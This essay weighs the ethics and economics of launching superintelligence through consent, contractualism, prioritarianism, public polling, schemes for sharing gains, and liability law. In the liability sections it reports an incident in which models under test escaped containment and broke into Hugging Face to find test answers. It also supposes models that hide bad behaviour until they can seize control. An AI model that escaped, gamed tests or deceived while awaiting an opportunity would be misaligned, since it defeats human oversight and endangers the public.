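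Some philosophers replace actual consent with hypothetical consent, by asking what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. John Harsanyi supposed that each person has an equal chance of being in anyone's position. People would then choose the arrangement with the highest expected value, so on Bostrom's assumptions they would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of very long lives. John Rawls supposed that people know nothing about their chances and so choose the arrangement whose worst position is least bad. Rawls's rule has no clear implication here, because a failed AI launch kills everyone, but without a launch some children will die of disease this week.

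The encyclopedia's entry on risk questions whether these thought experiments help with real dangers, because uncertainty about whether a machine will kill you is quite different from uncertainty about who you are. They also can't supply the actual consent that the argument from consent requires. A surgeon who operates on a patient who refused can't justify it by saying that a more rational patient would have agreed.

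Compensation is another possible substitute for consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers letting people infringe others' rights as long as they fully compensate their victims. One of his worries is that people would live in fear of certain harms even if they knew they would be compensated. The dead also cannot be compensated, so a developer who relied on compensation to justify a risk of extinction would have to pay people in advance.

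At the American value of a statistical life, compensating one person for a 10% risk of death would cost $1 million. Compensating all 8.3 billion people would cost $8.3 quadrillion, roughly 70 times the world's yearly output. The sum would be lower if people in poor countries accepted less, though paying them less for the same risk is itself a problem. The calculation also leaves out what people would gain from superintelligence, which might be enough compensation for some. Others would refuse any amount, so paying them would still mean imposing the risk without their consent.

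### Fair terms for each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is meant as a middle position between giving everyone a veto and adding up harms and benefits. On this view, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person may complain only on their own behalf, and different people's complaints are not added together. If a doctor can either save Ann's life or cure any number of other people's headaches, she should save Ann, because none of the others has a complaint as strong as Ann's.

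When an action only risks harm, it is unclear which complaints against it count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, Bob benefits from living in a city with cars until a careful driver accidentally kills him. Permitting cars was in his interest ex ante, judged by his prospects beforehand, but not ex post, judged by how things turned out. In a large city someone is practically certain to end up like Bob, so a strict ex post test would forbid driving. Scanlon favoured ex post judgement in 1998 but later changed his mind, crediting the philosopher Johann Frick.

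Frick's main example concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out three options:

| Vaccine | What happens | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | All of them, equally |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | About 1,000, and nobody can know who |
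| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed and 1,000 die | 1,000 whose names are known |

If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99. Every parent who cared only about their own child would choose it over the first. Frick concludes that the second vaccine is justifiable to each child, including those who die. The third is not, because the 1,000 named children had no chance of surviving. Under a strict ex post test, we would have to choose the first vaccine and leave a million children with a paralysed leg, since somebody is certain to die under either of the others.

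Rüger finds Frick's reasoning appealing but thinks it gives too much weight to ignorance. In his counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must either let him shoot at the weak box, which kills the person inside, or let him shoot at the other 25, which permanently disfigures those hostages and lowers their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualism tells you to save that person. If the boxes are opaque and not even the hostages know who is in which, shooting at the weak box gives each hostage an expected wellbeing of about 9.6, compared with 9.5 for the alternative, so the ex ante test says to let one of them die. Rüger doesn't see why not knowing who is in the weak box should make that right.

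The vaccine and glass box examples suggest that both kinds of judgement matter. It would be hard to tell a million children that each must lose the use of a leg to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk, or to tell Zeta's family that her death was fair because nobody had looked inside the box.

A company could therefore appeal to ex ante judgement and say that superintelligence improves everyone's prospects. On Bostrom's assumptions, this is true at a 10% risk if the only alternative is never to launch. Even a newborn with 80 years ahead would have better prospects with a 90% chance of 1,400. But it isn't true for people who do not want what the company offers. The entry on contractualism describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and dies when debris from an aircraft falls on him. He bore a risk from flying and expected no benefit from it. One reply is that Jeb still benefits from a society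 in which people may live as they choose, even when their choices impose small risks on others. This reply is reasonable for falling debris, which kills almost nobody, but not for a one-in-ten chance of killing Jeb and everyone he knows.

Another test of fairness is whether people exchange risks on equal terms. You may endanger me a little by driving because I may endanger you in the same way. The entry on risk extends this reasoning to exchanges of different risks and benefits, as long as the whole system is equitable and works to each person's advantage. AI companies have offered no such exchange so far. They expose everyone to danger without facing a similar danger from others in return, and the promised benefits depend on decisions other people cannot influence.

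### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%

One reader objected that Bostrom's go/no-go rule, which permits a launch at a 97% risk, would also permit killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The comparison is partly right, and the distinction between judging a choice before its outcome is known (ex ante) and afterwards (ex post) helps to explain which part.

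| Policy | Each person's prospects beforehand | How people fare afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at a 97% risk of killing everyone | A 3% chance of 1,400 years | Almost certainly everyone is dead; otherwise everyone lives for a very long time |
| Kill 97% of people chosen by lottery | A 3% chance of 1,400 years | 97% are dead and 3% live for a very long time |
| Kill a named 97% | Certain death for most, 1,400 years for the rest | 97% are dead and 3% live for a very long time |

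The third policy is unfair by either standard. The first two are identical ex ante, so someone who judges only by prospects can't condemn the lottery and approve the launch. Bostrom replies that the lottery would leave people radically unequal. This is an ex post difference, which matters to some egalitarians even when everyone's chances are the same.

The reply about inequality is correct, but it is a weak defence of the launch. Outcomes are more equal after a failed launch only because everyone is dead. The reader who raised the objection thinks the launch is worse than the lottery for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, since the lottery's survivors could have children.

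Bostrom's other reply is that killing people may be worse than allowing technology to advance. This is a more promising defence of a government that merely permits AI development than of the company that builds the system and switches it on, because the company acts and knows the odds. The company is less wicked than the organiser of a lottery because it does not want anyone to die, but that does not excuse it, just as it would not excuse someone who drops bricks from a roof without checking whether anyone is below.

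The two policies could also differ in whether people consent. Organisers could limit the lottery to volunteers, so anyone who preferred an ordinary life could stay out, though most of us would still find it horrifying. A launch that might kill everyone can't be limited to volunteers, so people who want to take the gamble would have to impose it on those who don't.

### People who never agreed to wait

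Supporters of faster development can make the same complaint about a moratorium. Someone dying of cancer did not agree to one either, and if superintelligence would have cured them, the people who delayed it decided that the patient would die.

Critics of this argument point out that a patient can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Barnett answers that the death is a harm we should try to prevent whether or not anyone can sue over it. He is right that the law does not settle the moral question.

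Contractualism gives the dying an unexpectedly strong case. Suppose a two-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, and superintelligence would give survivors 1,400 years. Launching now would deprive a healthy 30-year-old of about 70 expected years, while waiting would deprive a patient with one year left of about 1,260. If individual complaints are compared one by one rather than added together, the patient's is by far the strongest, and the developers should launch now however many healthy people would rather wait. Adding up the years favors waiting, because the roughly 1.5% of people who would die during the delay would together lose less than a third of what everyone else would gain.

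Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that contractualists should give to the Against Malaria Foundation before funding work on existential risk, because a donor can be highly confident of helping very poor people a great deal.

The rule against adding up complaints favors the patient, and many philosophers would take that as a reason to doubt the rule. Derek Parfit described a choice between giving one person 40 more years of life and giving five more years each to that person and as many as a million others. He thought it clearly false that we should choose the 40 years. The choice between launching and waiting has almost the same structure. An ex post test would also weaken the patient's case, because a healthy person killed by an early launch who would have survived a later one could complain just as strongly.

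The two complaints differ in an important way even if we don't add up claims across people. A dying patient may accept a dangerous experimental drug, and a good doctor may help them get it, but neither may make the patient's neighbours take it too. Scanlon holds that we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if doing so requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Accepting an extra five percentage points of risk to one's own life and one's children's lives is more than a moderate sacrifice. If the extra risk were one in a million, the patient's claim would be very hard to refuse.

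Those who impose a halt may still owe compensation to the dying. Nozick argued that when people ban a risky activity for their own protection, they should compensate those the ban disadvantages. In his example, people who forbid someone with epilepsy to drive might owe that person the cost of taxis. By the same reasoning, a society that paused the development of superintelligence for everyone's safety should spend generously on medical research that does not depend on superintelligence.

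### Who decides at present

The decision to take the risk currently rests mostly with a few companies. Russell believes that the head of every leading AI company would like to stop racing, but that investors would immediately replace anyone who stopped alone. Bove reports that the American government has tried to remove most state-level rules on AI.

Anthropic's control structure is meant to give some of this power to others. In 2023 the company announced that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can still change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

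This structure partly addresses the worry that people who profit from the risk will accept too much of it, because the trustees own no shares. But it is unclear whether the trustees would stop a dangerous launch, and shareholders who wanted faster growth might override them. The structure also does not provide consent, because the people who bear the risk choose neither the trustees nor the founders.

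### What the public wants

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Because both conditions must hold, neither scientists nor the public could authorise development alone. The statement doesn't define strong buy-in or specify which public must give it, so approval by referendum in one country or by a majority of the world's population would fit the wording.

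The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it has a reason to choose favourable wording, but surveys by others also find widespread unease.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
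|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 American adults | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed |
| Ipsos, 2024 | People in 32 countries | Excitement and nervousness about AI | More excitement in much of Asia, more nervousness in countries such as the United States and Britain |

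The two American surveys asked different questions and both found more worry than enthusiasm, so the result is unlikely to be due to how one question was worded. But all three surveys were done before September 2026, when warnings of extinction reached most of the public, and opinion may have changed since.

The *Ipsos AI Monitor 2024*, an international survey, gives reason not to treat Americans as typical. People in poorer countries may have more to gain from AI and may also have heard less about the risk of extinction. Ipsos surveys people online, so its respondents in those countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population.

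These surveys are good evidence against the claim that the public has already accepted the risk, but much weaker evidence about what people would accept. Someone who is more concerned than excited about AI may want a moratorium or better rules for chatbots in schools. A person can be very concerned about human survival and still think the risk is worth taking, as some people at AI companies do. None of the three questions in the table gives a probability of extinction or mentions a longer life as the reward. A more useful survey would ask for the highest risk people would accept in exchange for a stated benefit, and then ask again about a launch ten years later at half the risk.

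Even an accurate survey would not amount to consent. A pollster can estimate the views of 260 million American adults fairly accurately by asking 1,000 of them, but none of those adults, including the 1,000, has agreed to anything. A patient who tells a researcher that heart surgery sounds worthwhile has not authorised a surgeon to operate. To authorise the launch of an AI system, people would need to know that their decision was binding, have that particular system's dangers explained to them, and have a real possibility of refusing.

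## How gains and losses fall on different people

People who fully understood the dangers of launching an advanced AI could still disagree about it, because the same gamble is better for some than for others. An 85-year-old and a healthy student face the same risk of extinction, but only the student is likely to live long enough to benefit from a safer system launched later. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the best launch date is earlier for people who are old, sick, poor or miserable than for people who are comfortable and secure.

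### Age, health and income

Suppose a launch today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Suppose also that success would extend lives so much that each person cares only about their chance of getting that longer life. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, but anyone who dies during that year gets no longer life. This example is not Bostrom's own. The table applies rough American death rates to it.

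| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of a very long life if the launch is now | Chance if the launch is in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 30-year-old | 0.15% | 90% | 90.9% |
| 62-year-old | 1.1% | 90% | 90.0% |
| 85-year-old | 10% | 90% | 81.9% |
| Gravely ill patient | 50% | 90% | 45.5% |

The 62-year-old is at the dividing line between wanting to wait and not wanting to. The 30-year-old would want to keep waiting for about 11 years, until the risk had fallen to about 3%. Half of the gravely ill patients would die within the first year of that wait.

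Illness also reduces what a person has to lose. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, but would have 60 healthy years after a successful launch. The first is healthy, so a launch is worth a risk of up to 33%. The second is in constant pain and values each year at 30% of a healthy one, so the 40 years count as 12 and the acceptable risk rises to 80%.

Bostrom acknowledges that people's wishes may not match these interests. People disagree about the odds and care about their grandchildren, and a few want the profit or glory of building superintelligence. Häggström, for example, rejects Bostrom's bargain even though he is 58.

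People with different incomes also weigh the risk differently, because extra consumption is worth more to the poor. Jones does not work out an example with two people, but his first model can be used to do so. If γ for income is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where c is that consumption relative to the American average of about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth at a 2% annual risk of extinction, the benefits and risks balance for someone who values a year of life at 10/2, or 5, years of consumption.

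| | Average consumption ($40,000) | Half the average ($20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption | 6 | 2.5 |
| Best length of time to run the AI | None | 5.4 years |
| Total chance of extinction accepted | None | About 10% |
| What 5.4 years of AI would be worth to them | Like a permanent 19% cut in consumption | Like a permanent 13% rise |

The poorer person stops once their consumption reaches about $34,300, where a year of life is worth exactly five years of consumption. Their starting value of 2.5 is lower because money matters more to them, not because their life matters less. No single policy suits both people, because 5.4 years of AI would help one about as clearly as it would hurt the other.

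The exact dividing line depends on Jones's inputs. With the lower value of life in his later work (4.5 instead of 6), the average person would run the AI for about a year and the poorer person for about eight years, so they would still disagree.

The formula also breaks down for the very poor. Below about $11,400 a year, it values a year of life at less than the person consumes in that year, and below about $5,700 the value is negative. Jones notes that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since people would give up at least that much to have it. Most of the world's people live on less than $11,400 a year. If we hold the value at one year's consumption for them, the model implies that someone on $4,000 a year should run the AI for 21 years and accept a 35% chance of extinction, which reflects the model's limits more than what poor people want.

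### The prioritarian argument for speed

These differences matter more to a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that the worst-off people have less to lose from a launch and more to gain, and that the old and sick among them are less able to wait for the odds of a good outcome to improve. Giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date for society as a whole earlier.

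Suppose an early launch would take 10 expected years of life from each of nine healthy young people and give one old person 60 more. The young people would lose 90 years in total, so a simple sum favours waiting. A prioritarian who gives the old person's years double weight would count the gain as 120 years and favour the early launch.

This extra weight is separate from diminishing utility. In Bostrom's example, a $100 bill usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. But even if the rich person were out of cash and needed the money just as much to pay for a taxi, a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

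Bostrom thinks people in poor countries have less time to wait than people in rich countries, even though people in poor countries are younger on average. The gap in life expectancy can exceed 25 years at birth. He accepts that it narrows after adjusting for age, but he thinks people in rich countries still have more years left.

That reply looks doubtful for some large countries. Bostrom estimates how many years people have left by subtracting the world's median age from its life expectancy at birth. The same calculation with United Nations figures gives about 43 years for Indians and 36 for Japanese. Roughly 1.3% of Japan's population dies each year, compared with about 0.7% of India's, so a larger share of Japanese people would die during a year's delay. Within a country, poorer people usually do die younger, so the claim that the poor can't wait is much stronger within countries than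 between them, although poor people everywhere may still have more to gain from a better life.

### Four ways of counting a lifespan

A prioritarian must also decide whether old people count as badly off because they will die soon, or as fortunate because they have already lived a long time. Bostrom considers four answers.

| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
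|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and gravely ill | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| More years in total | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, the "full cup" | People who may die before 70 | Considerably later |

Bostrom tests these ways of comparing claims with two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 of a genetic condition without treatment. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. If only years already lived count, the 10-year-old has the stronger claim, which Bostrom finds implausible. He thinks that either the claims are equal, as they would be if total years count, or the 20-year-old's is stronger, because that patient has only 10 years left.

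Whether counting total years gives more weight to the old or the young depends on future death rates. If medicine keeps improving at its recent pace in rich countries, Bostrom expects that people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives. Today's children would benefit from many decades of progress, and today's centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. On those assumptions, a prioritarian gives older people more weight. But if death rates stay where they are, an 80-year-old American can expect to reach about 89 and a 20-year-old only about 80. The young would then be worse off, and counting total years would favour a later launch.

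In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern because life expectancy is low at birth but fairly high for people who reach young adulthood. Bostrom does not try to add up the effects there.

An expected medical breakthrough would change the weights again. If ordinary medicine were going to extend life to 200 years, but only after another 20 years of research, people likely to die before then would be far worse off than everyone else. Bostrom infers that a prioritarian would then favour an earlier launch. However, those who expected to live to see the breakthrough would have an excellent reason to wait, so the overall effect could go either way.

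The full cup view gives the strongest reason to delay a launch. It holds that the years before 70 matter most, so an 80-year-old has already had a full life and loses little if a launch goes wrong, while a 20-year-old could lose 50 of those years. A 10% risk of extinction therefore takes up to five of them from the 20-year-old on average. The view also gives the young extra weight because they are not guaranteed to reach 70. Bostrom rejects the view, but a prioritarian who accepts it can still favor a long wait.

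The prioritarian argument for speed therefore works best if the years a person has left determine how badly off they are. By that measure, an 85-year-old who has had a long and happy life gets more weight than a healthy 25-year-old who has had a hard one.

### Whether the poor would share the gains

The argument that poor people should want an early launch also assumes that they would receive the benefits. In Bostrom's models, everyone gets the same improvement. He notes that people who take part in a successful launch might profit disproportionately, and that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he treats both possibilities as outside the paper's scope.

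For the person living on $20,000, the expected loss of life from a year of AI is equivalent to losing 5% of a year's consumption (2% × 2.5). If the economy grows by 10% but their own consumption grows by less than 5%, they should refuse the gamble, as the average American does.

In the United States, workers' share of the income that businesses generate fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), and to 52.8% by the second quarter (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). If workers still received 60%, their pay would be about 14% higher for the same output. Most Americans own too little capital to benefit from the shift, according to Goldman's analysis (Lichtenberg, *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, 2026).

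AI can't have caused most of this fall, since it began decades before ChatGPT. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks that even recent productivity gains mostly came before AI. But the trend shows that output can grow for a long time while workers' share of it shrinks. Suppose AI raised total output by 71% over 5.4 years while workers' share fell from 52.8% to 40%. Someone who lived on wages would be about 30% richer, but even if they consumed only half the average, that gain would not quite make up for a 10% chance of extinction.

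The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) summarises a study of payroll records from the company ADP by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found no widespread job losses across the economy. But among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and pay changed little. It was largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment of experienced workers held steady or rose where AI helps them.

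Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI was widely used, and the gaps are smaller in national surveys. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used one such survey and found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployed. Both findings could be right, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may find other work and never be counted as unemployed.

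Companies increasingly give AI as a reason for cutting jobs. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that American employers blamed it for 142,393 announced cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total. That is fewer than one in 1,000 American jobs. The figure also counts announcements rather than actual job losses, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Total announced cuts fell by 41% from the year before, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of only 4.1% in October. But in November, insurers and makers of consumer products joined technology firms in citing AI.

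Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thinks who gains from AI depends largely on competition. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), he says AI could make workers more productive and help those on low and middle incomes the most. In a November speech covered by Reuters, he said small businesses could thrive if AI becomes cheap and available everywhere. If a handful of companies dominate, the gains could go mainly to their owners. He said that "no one knows the degree to which the benefits will be shared."

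Today's fairly small job losses are weak evidence that people who own no shares would be safe in a world with superintelligence. Superintelligence could replace nearly all paid work, and these people would then depend on whatever the owners or the government chose to give them.

Control of AI is even more unequal between countries than within them. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people had no internet access that year. About 94% of people in high-income countries were online, compared with 23% in low-income ones.

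People in poor countries might still receive the medicine, which matters more to Bostrom's argument than computing power. But they might have to wait for it, as they did for HIV treatment. Effective combination therapy arrived in 1996, but by 2003 only about 100,000 of the roughly four million people who needed it in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it. A superintelligence might make treatments so cheap that nobody would have to wait. If it did not, poor people would face the whole risk on the day it was launched but get the cure years after the rich.

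Some communities already pay part of the cost of building AI. PJM runs the electricity market for 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Its independent monitor estimated in 2025 that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for a year. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay some of it. Counties with data centres collect taxes from them, but households in other counties face higher bills without that tax revenue.

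### How much sharing could make up for

Several proposals would spread the gains more widely. Jones's formula gives a rough idea of how much money each person would need to make up for a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the permanent rise in yearly consumption that would leave someone no worse off, if γ for income is 2 and their consumption would otherwise stay the same. The figures are not Jones's own.

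| One-time risk of extinction | Person on $40,000 a year | Person on $20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,600 | $500 |
| 5% | $18,500 | $3,000 |
| 10% | $80,000 | $7,700 |
| 20% | No sum is enough | $33,300 |

One proposal is for governments to hold stakes in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. Alaska does something similar with oil money, and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Receiving $1,000 every year would make up for a one-time risk of about 0.4% for the person on $40,000 and 1.9% for the person on $20,000.

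A stake in today's AI companies would pay much less. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to be worth a combined $3 trillion or so. If the American government owned a tenth of both and earned 4% a year on it, each American would get about $35 a year. To pay every American $80,000, the government would need about $27 trillion a year, nearly all of current US output. Public stakes could therefore compensate people for a 10% risk only after enormous growth.

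A windfall commitment is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large, for example above 1% of the world's output. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. The promise costs a company almost nothing today, so companies might agree to it before they know which of them will make such profits. If a company later made $5 trillion a year and gave away half of everything above $1.2 trillion, each of the world's 8.3 billion people would get about $230 a year. That is a lot for someone living on $1,000 a year, but it would compensate the average American for a risk of only about 0.1%. The commitment might also be hard to enforce, because a company that controlled superintelligence could be more powerful than the courts.

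A basic income pays everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. Giving $40,000 a year to every person on Earth would cost almost three times what the world now produces. If output grew about 56-fold, the same payments would cost 5% of output. That growth would take about 40 years at 10% a year, and many of the people who bore the risk would have died by then, unless AI had also extended their lives.

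An extra $40,000 would make up for a one-time risk of death of about 8% for someone who keeps their job and already consumes $40,000, and about 21% for someone who keeps their job and consumes $20,000. But a basic income that only replaced wages lost to AI would leave people no richer than before, so it would not compensate them for any risk of death.

Sharing the gains answers the complaints of poor people better than those of comfortable people, who already have most of what money can buy. It would also require people to trust a promise, because nearly all of the money would come from the profits of a successful launch. Nobody could keep that promise after a failure, and the winners might not want to keep it even after a success.

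If output grew 1,000-fold, even slightly generous owners of AI might give everyone about $14,000 a year, the current world average, because doing so would take only 0.1% of output. A completely selfish owner would not, and once machines did all the work, would no longer need anyone else's labour or goodwill. The poor would therefore benefit far more from sharing rules that governments make binding before a launch than from relying on the owners' generosity, even if the rules guaranteed only a small percentage.

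### The dispute over present harms

Some critics object to weighing future gains against extinction, because AI is already hurting people. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors criticised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power.

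These harms often fall on people who already have little power. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Critics who want such problems dealt with first can say, as they can't about extinction, that the victims are identifiable, the harm is certain and regulators know how to reduce it.

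People who worry about extinction usually reply that the difference in the number of people affected outweighs the difference in certainty. Even a 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths. This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts a probability of that size. It does not persuade critics who regard such probabilities as guesses, but to dismiss the risk they would need a reason to think the probability is tiny, not merely unknown.

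The critics also fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, but weaker evidence about legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between the two kinds of risk.

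Outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and limits on the power of a few companies would help with both the harms of current AI and the risks of more advanced systems. A moratorium on developing more advanced AI might also slow the loss of entry-level jobs, though it would do nothing about harmful systems already in use. People concerned mainly with current harms and those concerned mainly with future risks conflict more directly over money, for example when a government must decide whether to pay for research on controlling superintelligence or for inspections of the software that employers use to screen applicants.

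Doubts about superintelligence also weaken the case for accepting risk. If superintelligence is too speculative to fear, the prospect of very long lives later cannot justify the harms AI causes today. If it is realistic, the people AI now harms have good reason to ask for binding promises about their share of the benefits, because they are often the same poor people whose interests are cited in the prioritarian argument for speed.

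## Liability and insurance for harm that developers cause

Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it, so it applies when an AI launch fails, whereas promises to share the profits of AI matter only if the launch succeeds. It is meant to correct what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money on disposal, while people downstream lose their drinking water. The owner doesn't pay for that loss, so the factory dumps too much.

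An AI developer keeps the profit from a risky launch but bears only part of the possible harm. If each life is valued at the usual $10 million, a 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. But a company worth $2 trillion can lose no more than that, so the same risk costs its shareholders $20 billion on average, or 1/1,700 of the expected harm. A $50 billion precaution that halved the risk would prevent $17 trillion of expected harm but save the shareholders only $10 billion, so a company that considered only its own finances would not pay for it.

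If an AI company destroyed the world, its managers would die too. That gives them a personal reason to be careful, but their own lives are a tiny part of the loss. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), describes the worry that a company will be too relaxed about destroying the world because that would be much worse for the world than for the company. Weil, a law professor, agrees and adds that companies also neglect much smaller harms.

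The threat of a lawsuit over extinction gives a developer no extra incentive to prevent it, because nobody would be left to sue and the company would lose everything anyway. Liability could reduce the risk of extinction only through lawsuits over smaller harms that happen first.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, victims must prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. A developer who skips a $1 million test that would have prevented $5 million of expected damage is probably negligent. A developer who takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing, even if the model then causes a billion dollars of damage. Negligence law therefore gives companies little reason to invent new precautions, or to hold back a model that nobody knows how to make safe.

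Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger biting off your hand and rubble from a dynamite blast hitting you. The tiger's owner and the blaster must pay however careful they were, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil would treat developing the most advanced AI in much the same way.

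A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from advanced AI models, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The institute argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the evidence about training and safety choices. That is a good reason for strict liability even when the developer was careless.

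### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability still fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes of that kind. He proposes that courts collect the shortfall earlier by awarding punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's actual loss, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

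Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model that has a 10% chance of causing an accident with $100 million of damage. The model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, a loss valued at $10 trillion. The expected harm from this disaster is $1 billion, but if it happened, the company could pay only about 1% of the loss. If courts add $10 billion to the award whenever the smaller accident happens, the company expects to pay an extra $1 billion (10% of $10 billion), which equals the expected harm from the disaster. The company then has a financial reason to take the larger danger seriously before any disaster happens.

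Punitive damages are limited by what a company can pay. If a company worth $2 trillion has a 10% chance of causing a warning accident, its expected payment is at most $200 billion. That is enough to cover the expected harm from a risk of killing every American of up to about 1 in 17,000. If the risk were 1%, $200 billion would be ten times the company's expected loss without punitive damages, but only 1/170 of the expected harm.

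Punitive awards would be hard to set, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off when the models escaped onto the internet through an unknown flaw. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed. The models did little lasting damage, so ordinary compensation would be small. If the practices behind the escape also carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, the right punitive award would be $10 million. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would be $10 billion, and no court could currently tell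 which figure was closer.

Trout (2024) suspects that such a noisy signal would do little to make companies careful, because a strong legal team might be a more reliable investment than safety research. Companies might also prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings but leave the catastrophic risk in place. Weil concedes this, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Better containment of models during tests probably qualifies. Training a model not to commit minor frauds might not, if the model just learns to wait for a better opportunity.

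### Objections to relying on lawsuits

Even under strict liability, victims must show that the developer's model caused their loss. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies a year, and a new model raises that to 1,500. The model caused a third of the break-ins, but if nobody can trace which ones, no victim can show that it more likely than not caused theirs. The developer then pays nothing. If the model raised the number to 2,500, it would have caused 60% of the break-ins, and all the victims might win, including the 1,000 whom criminals would have attacked anyway. Records of what a model did would help, but someone who downloads a model can run it without keeping any.

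A catastrophe may also come without a warning case. In the example above, the award was $10 billion because the smaller accident had a 10% chance of happening. If that chance were 0.1%, the award would have to be $1 trillion, ten times what the company is worth. A model that behaved well until it was able to seize control would produce no warning cases. Many alignment researchers worry most about this scenario, and liability would do little to prevent it.

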